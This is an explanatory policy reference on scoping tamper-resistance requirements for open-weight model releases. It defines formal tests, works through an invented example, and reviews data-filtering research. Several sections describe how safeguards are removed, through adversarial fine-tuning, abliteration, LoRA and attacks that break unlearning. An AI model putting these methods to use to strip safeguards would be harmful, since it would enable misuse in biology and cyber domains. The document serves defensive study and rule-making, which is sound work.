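# Should Open-Weight Release Rules Require Tamper Resistance in One Hazard Domain or Across the Whole Model?

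## The release requirement and its two possible scopes

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces, and they hold what the model has learned. A large language model has billions of them. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code. The weights alone are still enough for someone else to modify the model.

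A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, a university can study the model's internals, and speakers of a language that the big developers neglect can train it to serve them better. The same access lets users remove the developer's safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this has raised the question of whether some open-weight models should meet special requirements before release.

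One possible rule would require tamper resistance, meaning that undoing a safeguard by changing the model takes a lot of data, compute and skill. A developer could publish a model able to give serious help with, say, biological weapons only if the safeguards against that help withstood attempts to train them away. Such a model usually also has safeguards against writing malware, running scams and encouraging self-harm. The rule could require tamper resistance for the biology safeguards alone or for all of them.

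### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A developer cannot recall model weights after publishing them. It can stop offering the model, but existing copies keep working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face when the paper was written.

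A closed model runs alongside separate safety software. One program blocks dangerous requests, and another checks the answers before they go out. Staff also search the logs for abuse and close accounts. These safeguards work because every request passes through the developer's servers. Someone who runs the weights on a rented machine can leave out the filters and sends no logs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) makes the same point about access rules, which cannot be enforced once the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reviews the companion guidance for frontier models in general. For medium risks, that guidance relies on identity checks, API filters and oversight of where the model runs, all of which require control that the developer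 loses with open release.

Only what the developer trained into the model remains, and a user can train the model further. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and usually small set of examples. For each example, the training software compares the model's output with the desired one and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that narrows the gap. After enough steps, the model behaves more like the examples. A popular variant, LoRA, needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, so a competent programmer with one machine can do it.

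Fine-tuning works the same way whether the examples show hospital shorthand or compliance with requests that the model used to refuse. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the harmful use before releasing gpt-oss. The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to near zero, and it kept its general abilities.

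*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards hold, uses "tampering" broadly, for changes to a model's weights or to its internal activity. The term includes methods that need no further training, such as "abliteration", in which the user finds and deletes the direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. It also includes benign fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident, as can happen when a company adapts a model for customer service. Most misusers would not need to tamper with a model themselves, because anyone can download a copy that has already been altered. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of abliterated copies of gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

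So the safeguards that count are those inside the weights. A behavioural safeguard, such as training a model to refuse, changes what the model will do but leaves its knowledge in place. Alternatively, the developer can keep a domain's text out of the data before the model first trains (pretraining data filtering) or try to suppress the knowledge afterwards (unlearning). Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that the most a developer can hope for is to make this burdensome. A rule that safeguards must "withstand tampering" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies how much tampering.

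### What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is the level of ability in a hazard domain, such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, at which extra conditions apply. Developers tend to define thresholds in words rather than numbers. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches "High" in biology when it can "provide meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" that allows them to create a known biological threat. Counterfactual uplift is help beyond what the novice could get without the model.

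The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* uses a similar threshold, AIs "significantly helping amateurs" with bioweapons. It guesses that publishing the weights of such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had that ability. It also gives a reason to hesitate before withholding weights: open models speed up safety research, and so may lower the risk of an AI takeover, which its author considers worse.

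Testing a threshold requires turning its wording into a score, which takes a good deal of judgement. Wallace and colleagues used questions on debugging laboratory protocols, the unwritten know-how of bench work and planning biological attacks. Most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The team did not draw a final conclusion from the scores alone, and said that OpenAI's decision also weighed threat models and available safeguards.

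Open weights also change which version of a model should be tested. The developer of a closed model can test it as customers use it, with refusals and filters on. For an open model, Tse and colleagues would measure the most capability that a well-resourced outsider could extract by fine-tuning. Under this approach, an open model counts as crossing a threshold with less ability at release than a closed model would need.

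OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If biology tracks those benchmarks, open models should have reached about that level by the summer of 2026. But crossing a capability threshold needn't settle what to do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls such a threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if, for instance, close substitutes for one of them are already available.

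### How far existing proposals reach

The proposals that come closest to stating a scope are clearer about what triggers the rule than about how much of the model it covers. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones, with red lines for cyber offence, biology, chemistry, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. A model that crosses any one of these lines goes into the red zone, and the developer suspends or postpones the whole release "pending re-evaluation". The framework doesn't specify what the re-evaluation has to show. If a model crossed only the biology line, durably removing its hazardous biology capabilities would seem to be enough. Yet the framework also treats tamper resistance as something to test across weight-level safeguards generally, against modifications including fine-tuning, pruning and model merging.

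Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, come closer to requiring tamper resistance across the whole model. They would sort AI systems into three tiers of access by capability, autonomy, domain of use, and declared purpose and safety record, and assign each system the highest tier it reaches on any of these. A regulator would check, among other things, "whether its safeguards survive adversarial fine-tuning", and they don't limit this check to any one domain. A system whose safeguards can be removed gets the narrowest access its tier permits, or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. But weights in the top tier are never made public, so a developer whose model is capable enough to reach a biology threshold might gain nothing from making it tamper-resistant.

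Sophie's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out options for the United States on biosecurity alone, most of which would apply only if the government found the risk from open-weight models unacceptable. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only on "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated", a condition that could cover one hazard domain or the whole model.

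### The scopes as tests

The definitions that follow are this reference's own, written so that a tester could in principle run them. They need some notation:

- M is the model that the developer wants to release.
- D is the list of hazard domains, and T_d is the threshold score for domain d.
- B is the attacker's budget of data, compute and skill.
- W_d(M) is the highest score in domain d that any attack within budget B can get out of M.
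- X is the set of domains whose thresholds the model has crossed.

The domain-specific requirement covers only the crossed domains:

W_d(M) < T_d for every d in X.

A middle form, the all-listed-domains requirement, lets one crossing bring in the whole list:

if X is not empty, W_d(M) < T_d for every d in D.

The whole-model requirement goes beyond hazard domains. Let S be the set of the model's safeguards, and give each safeguard s a measure of how well it works, q_s, and a minimum, m_s. Then:

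if X is not empty, q_s ≥ m_s for every safeguard s in S, after every attack within budget B.

If S includes a cap on capability in each listed domain, anything that passes the whole-model test also passes the other two.

The best argument for the domain-specific form is that researchers have had some success with it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained without text on dual-use biology kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, tested the refusals of 21 models and found at least one highly effective attack on each. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* suggests that biology might be separable because much of the dangerous knowledge consists of specific protocols, reagents and results, which a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out by reasoning. The company, which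 publishes open models itself, calls this an open research question.

The argument for a whole-model requirement is that a single training run can remove a model's refusals in several domains, including scams and malware. Some serious harms can also occur without a model reaching any capability threshold. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

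The whole-model test has two problems that the capability tests lack. First, crude fine-tuning can leave a model that agrees to everything but can do very little. In a capability test, such a model scores badly and never sets the maximum, but a test of refusals would count it as a successful attack. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, and a whole-model rule would need a similar condition. Second, if the set S means whatever safeguards the developer chose to build, a developer who builds none cannot fail the test, so a workable rule would have to prescribe the list.

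The attacker's budget probably matters as much as the scope. At the low end, dozens of training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods of tamper-resistant fine-tuning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At the high end, an attacker who could afford to train a comparable model from scratch does not need the published weights, so testing against a budget that large is not useful. Wallace and colleagues chose a budget in between. They assumed an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialist data and spends a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing time, but could not build a model like gpt-oss alone.

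The budget should match the most capable group likely to republish the model, even though the threshold is about novices. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

"Any attack" is also an ideal, because testers can only run the attacks they think of. Hossain and colleagues ran nine kinds on each model and searched over 40 settings for each kind. A better attack may still exist, so the worst case they measured is a lower bound on the true one. Most developers do far less. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four evaluation practices they propose, and most met none.

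### Removing the knowledge or keeping capability low

The tests above require a model's capability to stay below a threshold after an attack. A legislator might instead require the developer to remove the dangerous knowledge. The same model can pass under one wording and fail under the other, even though the two sound interchangeable.

| What the developer did | "Remove the knowledge" | "Keep capability low after attack" |
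|---|---|---|
| Filtered the domain out, and no attack within budget restores it | Pass | Pass |
| Filtered the domain out, but an attack within budget restores it | Pass | Fail |
| Left the knowledge in, with refusals that outlast every attack within budget | Fail | Pass |
| Used unlearning that only hides the knowledge | Fail | Fail |

The row on lasting refusals is hypothetical for now, but it matters for the rule's wording. If someone invented such a method, an outcome rule would allow it and a removal rule would not.

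Filtering can also fail an outcome rule when a user supplies the missing information. Casper and colleagues describe a model without knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them, with no change to its weights, when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A rule-maker who adopts the outcome wording has to decide whether giving the model documents or a web browser counts as an attack. Wallace and colleagues gave their adversarial version of gpt-oss a browser because browsing had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work.

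Removal is also hard to verify, because inspecting a model's weights doesn't reveal whether knowledge of virology is missing. An inspector can check the developer's filtering records, which are evidence only of effort, or try to bring the knowledge back, which is already an outcome test. Unlearning shows why records and surface checks aren't enough. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods, so a model can appear to lack knowledge it still has.

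### Deciding which thresholds a model has crossed

Every version of the rule depends on X, the set of crossed domains. Testing a model as released can't reliably identify X, because refusals lower the model's scores. On Gryphon Free Response, a long-form biology test, the version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the human expert baseline.

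Fine-tuning the refusals away before scoring solves that problem, but not the one created by data filtering. If the developer filtered biology out of the training data, the model scores low in biology even without refusals and never appears to cross the threshold. Under the domain-specific requirement, this is harmless as long as the score stays low after a full attack, because the model then meets the condition that crossing would have imposed. It matters a great deal under the wider forms, where crossing the threshold in biology extends the requirement to cybersecurity, chemistry and the refusals. A developer with a good biology filter would avoid all of those demands.

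If the trigger were the model's own worst case at budget B, the domain-specific rule and the all-listed-domains rule would give the same answer for every model, and so would the whole-model rule if its safeguards include the capability caps. A model with W_d(M) at or above T_d in any domain would trigger the requirement and automatically fail it, while a model below T_d in every domain would have no requirement to meet.

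The rule's scope matters only if its trigger depends on what the model could have done without the treatment. The cleanest way to measure this is to train a comparison model identically but on unfiltered data. At full scale that means paying for a second training run, so a rule-maker might accept a smaller pair of models or a closely related model. Wallace and colleagues used a related model. They compared gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had this cut. The two scored about the same in biology. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that the cut made little difference, which the gpt-oss scores alone could not have shown. The other option is to estimate the worst case by fine-tuning the model with a budget well above B, large enough to teach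 it what the filter left out.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has a model that is strong in biology, fairly strong in hacking and weak in chemistry. Each domain has a test scored from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 60. The developer has filtered biology out of the version it wants to release and kept an unfiltered version for comparison. Refusals are switched off for all the scores below. The full attack adds $1 million of specialist training in each domain.

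| Domain | Unfiltered comparison model | Filtered model | Filtered model after full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 74 | 31 | 49 |
| Cybersecurity | 57 | 57 | 64 |
| Chemistry | 22 | 22 | 27 |

If the trigger is the unfiltered comparison model's score before any specialist training, biology has crossed its threshold with a score of 74, but cybersecurity, with a score of 57, has not.

Under the domain-specific requirement, the developer must show that biology stays below 60 after the full attack. The result is 49, so the developer can release the weights. No one has to examine the cybersecurity result of 64, although an attacker with the stated budget would end up with a model above the threshold in that domain.

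The model fails the all-listed-domains requirement. It passes in chemistry with a score of 27, so the developer pays only for the test there. It fails in cybersecurity by a few points, so the developer must either lower that score, which may be much harder than filtering biology was, or withhold the weights.

The whole-model requirement also covers the model's refusals. The rule might require that, after an attack, the model still refuse at least 90% of a standard set of requests about scams, malware, self-harm and each kind of weapon. One cheap round of fine-tuning cuts that rate to nearly zero, so the model fails on every topic, even chemical weapons, where it has little dangerous knowledge to reveal. With current refusal training, the developer could not release this model, no matter how much it spent or how well it had dealt with biology.

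These verdicts depend on the trigger. If the tester had run the full attack on the comparison model before deciding which thresholds it had crossed, cybersecurity would have scored about 64 and counted as crossed. The domain-specific requirement would then have blocked the release, just as the all-listed-domains one does. In general, when the trigger and the test use the same attacks, a domain that doesn't cross its threshold at the trigger stage would also pass the test, provided that the filtering didn't raise its score. If the tester had instead looked only at the filtered model before the attack, the scores would have been 31, 57 and 22, so no threshold would have been crossed and none of the three requirements would have applied. The developer could then publish a model that reaches 64 in cybersecurity after an attack and whose refusals anyone can remove, even if the rule's text said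 "whole model".

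## Filtering a hazard domain out of the pretraining data

In the worked example, filtering kept the invented model's biology score below the threshold even after a costly attack. The most detailed public evidence on whether a real filter can do something similar is *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at the open-research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several small models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, then attacked them. The models had the same architecture and were trained on the same amount of text, so differences in knowledge between them should come from the filter.

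### How the filter works

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, which it reads as tokens (words or pieces of words). The web collection in this experiment held about 410 million documents, far too many for people to check, so the researchers needed an automatic filter that used little compute. They also needed labelled examples of what to remove.

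The examples came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public collection of test questions and papers. The questions test less dangerous knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. One question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, comes with 24,453 papers on threat-related topics and 66,360 on general biology.

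In the first stage, a program searches each document for keywords from a blocklist. The researchers had a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 of the threat-related papers and pick out scientific terms that rarely occur in general text. The same model then checked each term individually for relevance to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology, keeping only those with at least 40% of their appearances in threat-related papers. The final blocklist has 6,178 terms. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in the training data without further checks. The keyword search needs no specialised chips and very little computation.

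The blocklist is broad. It includes "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics" as well as the names of virus families. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, it flagged 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was threat-related. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites this low precision as an example of the method's main difficulty, which is getting good labels for so much text.

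In the second stage, a classifier estimated how likely each flagged document was to be threat-related. The researchers used ModernBERT-Large, which is small enough to process a large collection with little compute, and trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples. Their original examples were nearly all scientific papers, but the same knowledge could appear in a lecture transcript, an exam or a news article, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added labelled web pages. They removed documents that scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a low cut-off chosen because they preferred losing harmless documents to keeping hazardous ones. In a variant with a cut-off of 0.5, the two stages removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents.

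The last step is to train a model from scratch on the remaining data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion, used in a final phase called annealing, came from a mixture with a larger share of academic and instructional text. Training for the filtered models used a small part of the data twice to make up for the removed documents.

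Most of the results concern two filters. The strong filter uses only the blocklist and removes every document it flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining documents (the first 500 billion tokens) the same way, but sends flagged annealing documents to the classifier. It removed 4.96% of annealing documents. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

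Training one model took about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building both stages of the filter and running them over all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as much, and about half of that was used to generate examples for the classifier. The filtering work grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model, so the share should be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text. The extra computation is therefore a weak objection to requiring a filter. A more serious objection is that filtering may remove harmless knowledge along with the hazardous kind.

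### What the filtered models lost and kept

Each WMDP-Bio question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore used two stricter versions. The first leaves out 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. The second is a "cloze" test of 1,076 questions that doesn't show the model the options together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice.

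| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, stricter multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag (likely next event) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

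On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they beat chance by 9 or 10 points, roughly half the unfiltered model's 18-point margin. Some of the remaining margin may come from using general biology to rule out implausible options, and some may come from threat-related knowledge that got past the filter, but the scores can't separate the two.

The researchers ruled out the possibility that scores dropped because the filter had removed so many biology quizzes that the model no longer recognised the format. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice practice documents, with flagged biology removed. Both models gained about 2 points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

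Filtering did little damage to general test scores. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely lowered it. The weak filter's 7-point gain on LAMBADA is unlikely to come from removing virology text. It probably reflects large variation between training runs, in which case differences of a point or so elsewhere in the table mean little.

The researchers also tested ordinary biology with MMLU's high-school and college questions and found only minor effects. They left out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions because those subjects overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. That was reasonable for their purposes, but a vaccine researcher would notice the loss in virology first. The evidence that filtering spares harmless biology therefore covers student-level knowledge, but not the specialist knowledge closest to the hazard.

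All of these models, including the unfiltered one, are weak by current standards. The team stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model could answer half of the full WMDP-Bio set. On the stricter multiple-choice version, the unfiltered model scores 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from 2024, scores 65%. The models had no chat training and handled only text. A test of recalled facts doesn't measure whether a model can find the fault in a failed experiment or carry out a long plan with software tools. A threshold based on those abilities would require separate filtering experiments.

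### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

For the adversarial fine-tuning, the researchers trained each model on WMDP's threat-related papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times per model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA, and each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier work stopped at 3,000 steps. The test was also demanding because WMDP-Bio's questions were drawn from these same papers.

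Every model improved under the attack, but according to EleutherAI's own summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models were still noticeably worse on WMDP-Bio than the unfiltered model when the attack ended. The comparison method, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when the hazardous topic comes up. Models protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of fine-tuning.

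An attacker who wants to restore a removed capability to the level of an untreated model needs data, compute or money. The experiment shows that this takes more than 305 million tokens for this model and these papers, but not how many more, because the attack ended before the capability reached that level. It also doesn't settle whether a filtered model would pass a domain-specific requirement. If the unfiltered model is far enough above the requirement's threshold, the filtered model can cross the threshold while remaining less capable than the unfiltered one.

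The attack was small compared with pretraining, using about one token for every 1,800 the model had already been trained on. The researchers note that anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get. WMDP's papers are harmless enough to share, but a collection of truly hazardous material would take more expertise to assemble. They say it is not well understood how much such a collection would help an attacker.

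The version of *Deep Ignorance* published at a 2026 conference also tests whether an attacker would do better with the documents that the filter had removed. The researchers took 80,000 of the removed documents that the classifier had scored as most threat-related, fine-tuned on about 150 million tokens of them, and compared the result with fine-tuning on the same amount of WMDP papers. The papers restored more of the filtered knowledge, especially on the cloze test. This makes the main result more convincing, since the team seems to have picked the stronger of the two attacks. The researchers add that the gap would probably close for an attacker who had everything the filter removed.

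The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test except one, an attack that alters the model's internal activity as it processes the question, without changing the weights. This attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze test. The researchers suspect, but don't directly show, that it taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which would make the result more a problem with the test than with the filter.

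The team also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the threat-related papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data. This slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack on multiple-choice tests. On the other tests, it was more likely to raise the models' scores than to lower them, perhaps because even false biology made the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

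The clearest result came from benign fine-tuning, in which the researchers repeated the attack with the same settings but used ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio did not change, because these models had no hidden knowledge for the training to uncover. Circuit breaking soon stopped working under the same treatment, so a hospital that trained a circuit-broken model on its own records could accidentally restore hazardous knowledge without noticing.

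The protection depends on the subject of the fine-tuning data. WMDP's threat-related papers are published research, the kind a virology group might use to adapt a model for its own work. That fine-tuning would have a benign purpose, but its data would be much like the data used in the adversarial attack, so regulators could not expect a filter to distinguish the two.

Filtering has been more durable in some cases than in others. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that 50 steps were enough to restore a filtered capability in Evo 2, a model of biological sequences.

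### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

To measure how much an attacker gains by putting the missing information in the prompt, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the threat-related papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert, but trivial for one with the abstract. They tested each model twice, once without the abstracts ("closed-book") and once with them ("open-book").

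The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test and slightly below the unfiltered model on the open-book test. The open-book result is expected, because answering a question from a passage requires reading comprehension and some general biology, both of which the filter was designed to preserve.

Models with both filtering and circuit breaking failed to answer correctly even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking interferes with any processing of the topic, wherever the information comes from. The combination also made the models more resistant to prompts that contained worked examples. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test, because the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the abstract supplied the information that the filter had removed.

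How serious this is depends on what the attacker already has. In the test, the model is given exactly the right passage. *Deep Ignorance* points out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person can use the same tool, so the model adds little. That argument is strongest for single facts, which are what the test covers, and weaker when the hard part is finding a hundred relevant papers, judging which are reliable and fitting them together. A capable model might do that much better than an amateur, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model is too weak to show whether filtering would prevent it.

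This result makes it hard for a rule-maker to decide whether supplying documents should count as an attack. If it does, no safeguard in this study would keep scores low once the attacker also fine-tunes. If it doesn't, a filtered model can pass the test even though every user can supply documents.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard each document whole, but documents often mix hazardous and harmless text. A news story about hydroponic farming, for example, may contain one sentence on food poisoning. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some French from phrases scattered through those pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens.

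They chose medicine as the forget domain, the knowledge that an intervention is meant to remove. The retain domain, the knowledge it is meant to leave intact, was everything else. They paid special attention to biology because it is so closely related to medicine. Medicine here includes clinical knowledge, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology, but not public health or psychiatry. Like WMDP-Bio, it is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a stand-in because the models they had the budget to train were too small to have any dangerous abilities worth measuring.

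Only about 23% of documents in their data had no medical tokens. Their document-level classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, and about half the tokens in those documents were not medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and misses medical passages in the documents it keeps.

Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents, because whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computer security depends on the words around it. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 medical features in an existing model and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended each mark to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter"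 and not just the last word. Running this over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, which reads text in both directions, and used it to label the rest.

They tried two ways to keep a model from learning the marked tokens:

- **Loss masking.** The model still reads the medical tokens, but the training software makes no adjustment for how well it predicted them. The surrounding text remains coherent. The model can still pick up something about medicine, because it sees the words as context.
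- **Removal.** The software also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This cuts off more of the knowledge and leaves holes in the sentences.

The pair trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the 521-million-parameter models, they set the filters to remove anywhere from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently harmed biology ability less than document filtering did.

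They measured the effect of scale by how well each model predicts medical articles. Suppose that a filtered model trained with compute C reaches a certain level of error on those articles, and that an unfiltered model needs only compute C′ to reach the same level. The compute slowdown is then

slowdown = C / C′.

In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30-fold, and token removal caused one of more than 7,000-fold. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Both filters had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because a method that worked only on small models would not help with those that cross capability thresholds.

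Error in predicting text is an imperfect measure of ability, and loss masking directly distorts the measure by stopping the model from practising on medical text. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on exam questions. Those trained on filtered data scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the United States medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered their scores slightly in biology but not noticeably in more distant subjects.

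They also tested free responses, which *Deep Ignorance* did not. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers to common health questions, and it marked the models trained with token filtering correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. The filtered models answered ordinary requests about as well as the unfiltered one. These results make it less likely that filtering only lowers scores on multiple-choice tests, though a model of this size answers health questions poorly even without filtering.

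### How well token filtering resists fine-tuning

The 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little medicine the model learned in pretraining. It doesn't measure how much training an attacker would need to restore that knowledge, because the attacker starts from a model that has already learned language, biology and much else. To estimate that amount, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical articles until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a finished model's internal activity on a topic towards random noise.

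| Safeguard on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuning tokens needed to undo it, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering with loss masking | 3 |
| Token filtering with removal | 13 |

Token removal still performs best, but its lead over document filtering is about ninefold here, compared with more than 200-fold in the compute slowdown. A rule-maker who used the larger number to measure tamper resistance would badly overrate the method.

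The result for document filtering is also much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering beat the post-training safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The two experiments differ in model size, topic breadth, the safeguard used for comparison and the measure of success, so it is hard to say which difference explains the gap. Medicine is a very broad domain, and an attacker who wants to restore a model's medical knowledge can train on a vast published literature. Narrow knowledge that appears in few documents might be harder to restore. No one has yet run both tests on the same models to find out.

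Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a proportion of pretraining compute, whichever safeguard they had. The proportion fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's relative advantage grew with size. But a developer can't assume that undoing a filter will take the same share of pretraining compute at 1.8 billion parameters as at a hundred times that size. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a domain from the few passages a filter misses. Neither group tested models large enough to check this.

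Training may provide more tamper resistance than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression of medical knowledge to a filter at one billion parameters, which raised the number of tokens needed to recover that knowledge more than 20-fold.

### Training a filtered model to refuse

A developer who filters a domain may still want the model to decline questions about it, since a confident wrong answer about botulism, for example, is also dangerous. Earlier work on toxic text gave some reason to expect that filtering would make it harder to train the model to do this, because models that had seen less toxic text were harder to train to handle it properly. *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtering toxic text gave no durable protection.

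Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused no more of the ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking had a slightly lower refusal rate than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

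They attribute this to the model only having to separate text of a kind it has trained on from text of a kind it hasn't, which is easier than judging whether a familiar word is being used in a toxic way. This implies that the model would struggle to distinguish between kinds of text that were both filtered out, which they confirmed in their smallest models. Those trained with token filtering could tell medicine from other subjects but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered two neighbouring hazard domains could probably train the model to refuse both, but might struggle to set different rules for each.

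So a developer can use both safeguards, and with token removal the filter makes the refusals more accurate. This doesn't make the refusals tamper-resistant. The experiment only tested whether a developer can add them, and an attacker could presumably still train them out. The model would then try to answer but could give little information about the filtered domain.

### Why the decision comes early

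Developers can't leave filtering until they know how capable a model is, even though filtering only the later part of training would be much easier to arrange. Rathi and Radford trained a series of models in which loss masking began at different points. Masking that began 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective, measured by the compute slowdown, than masking from the start.

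A developer therefore has to choose before training which domains to filter, but a domain-specific requirement applies only once the model has crossed a threshold. If the developer filters biology and the finished model crosses the threshold in chemistry, the remedy with the best evidence is to retrain from scratch with chemistry filtered too. Developers could guard against this by filtering every domain where a model might cross a threshold, but the model would lose some harmless knowledge in each.

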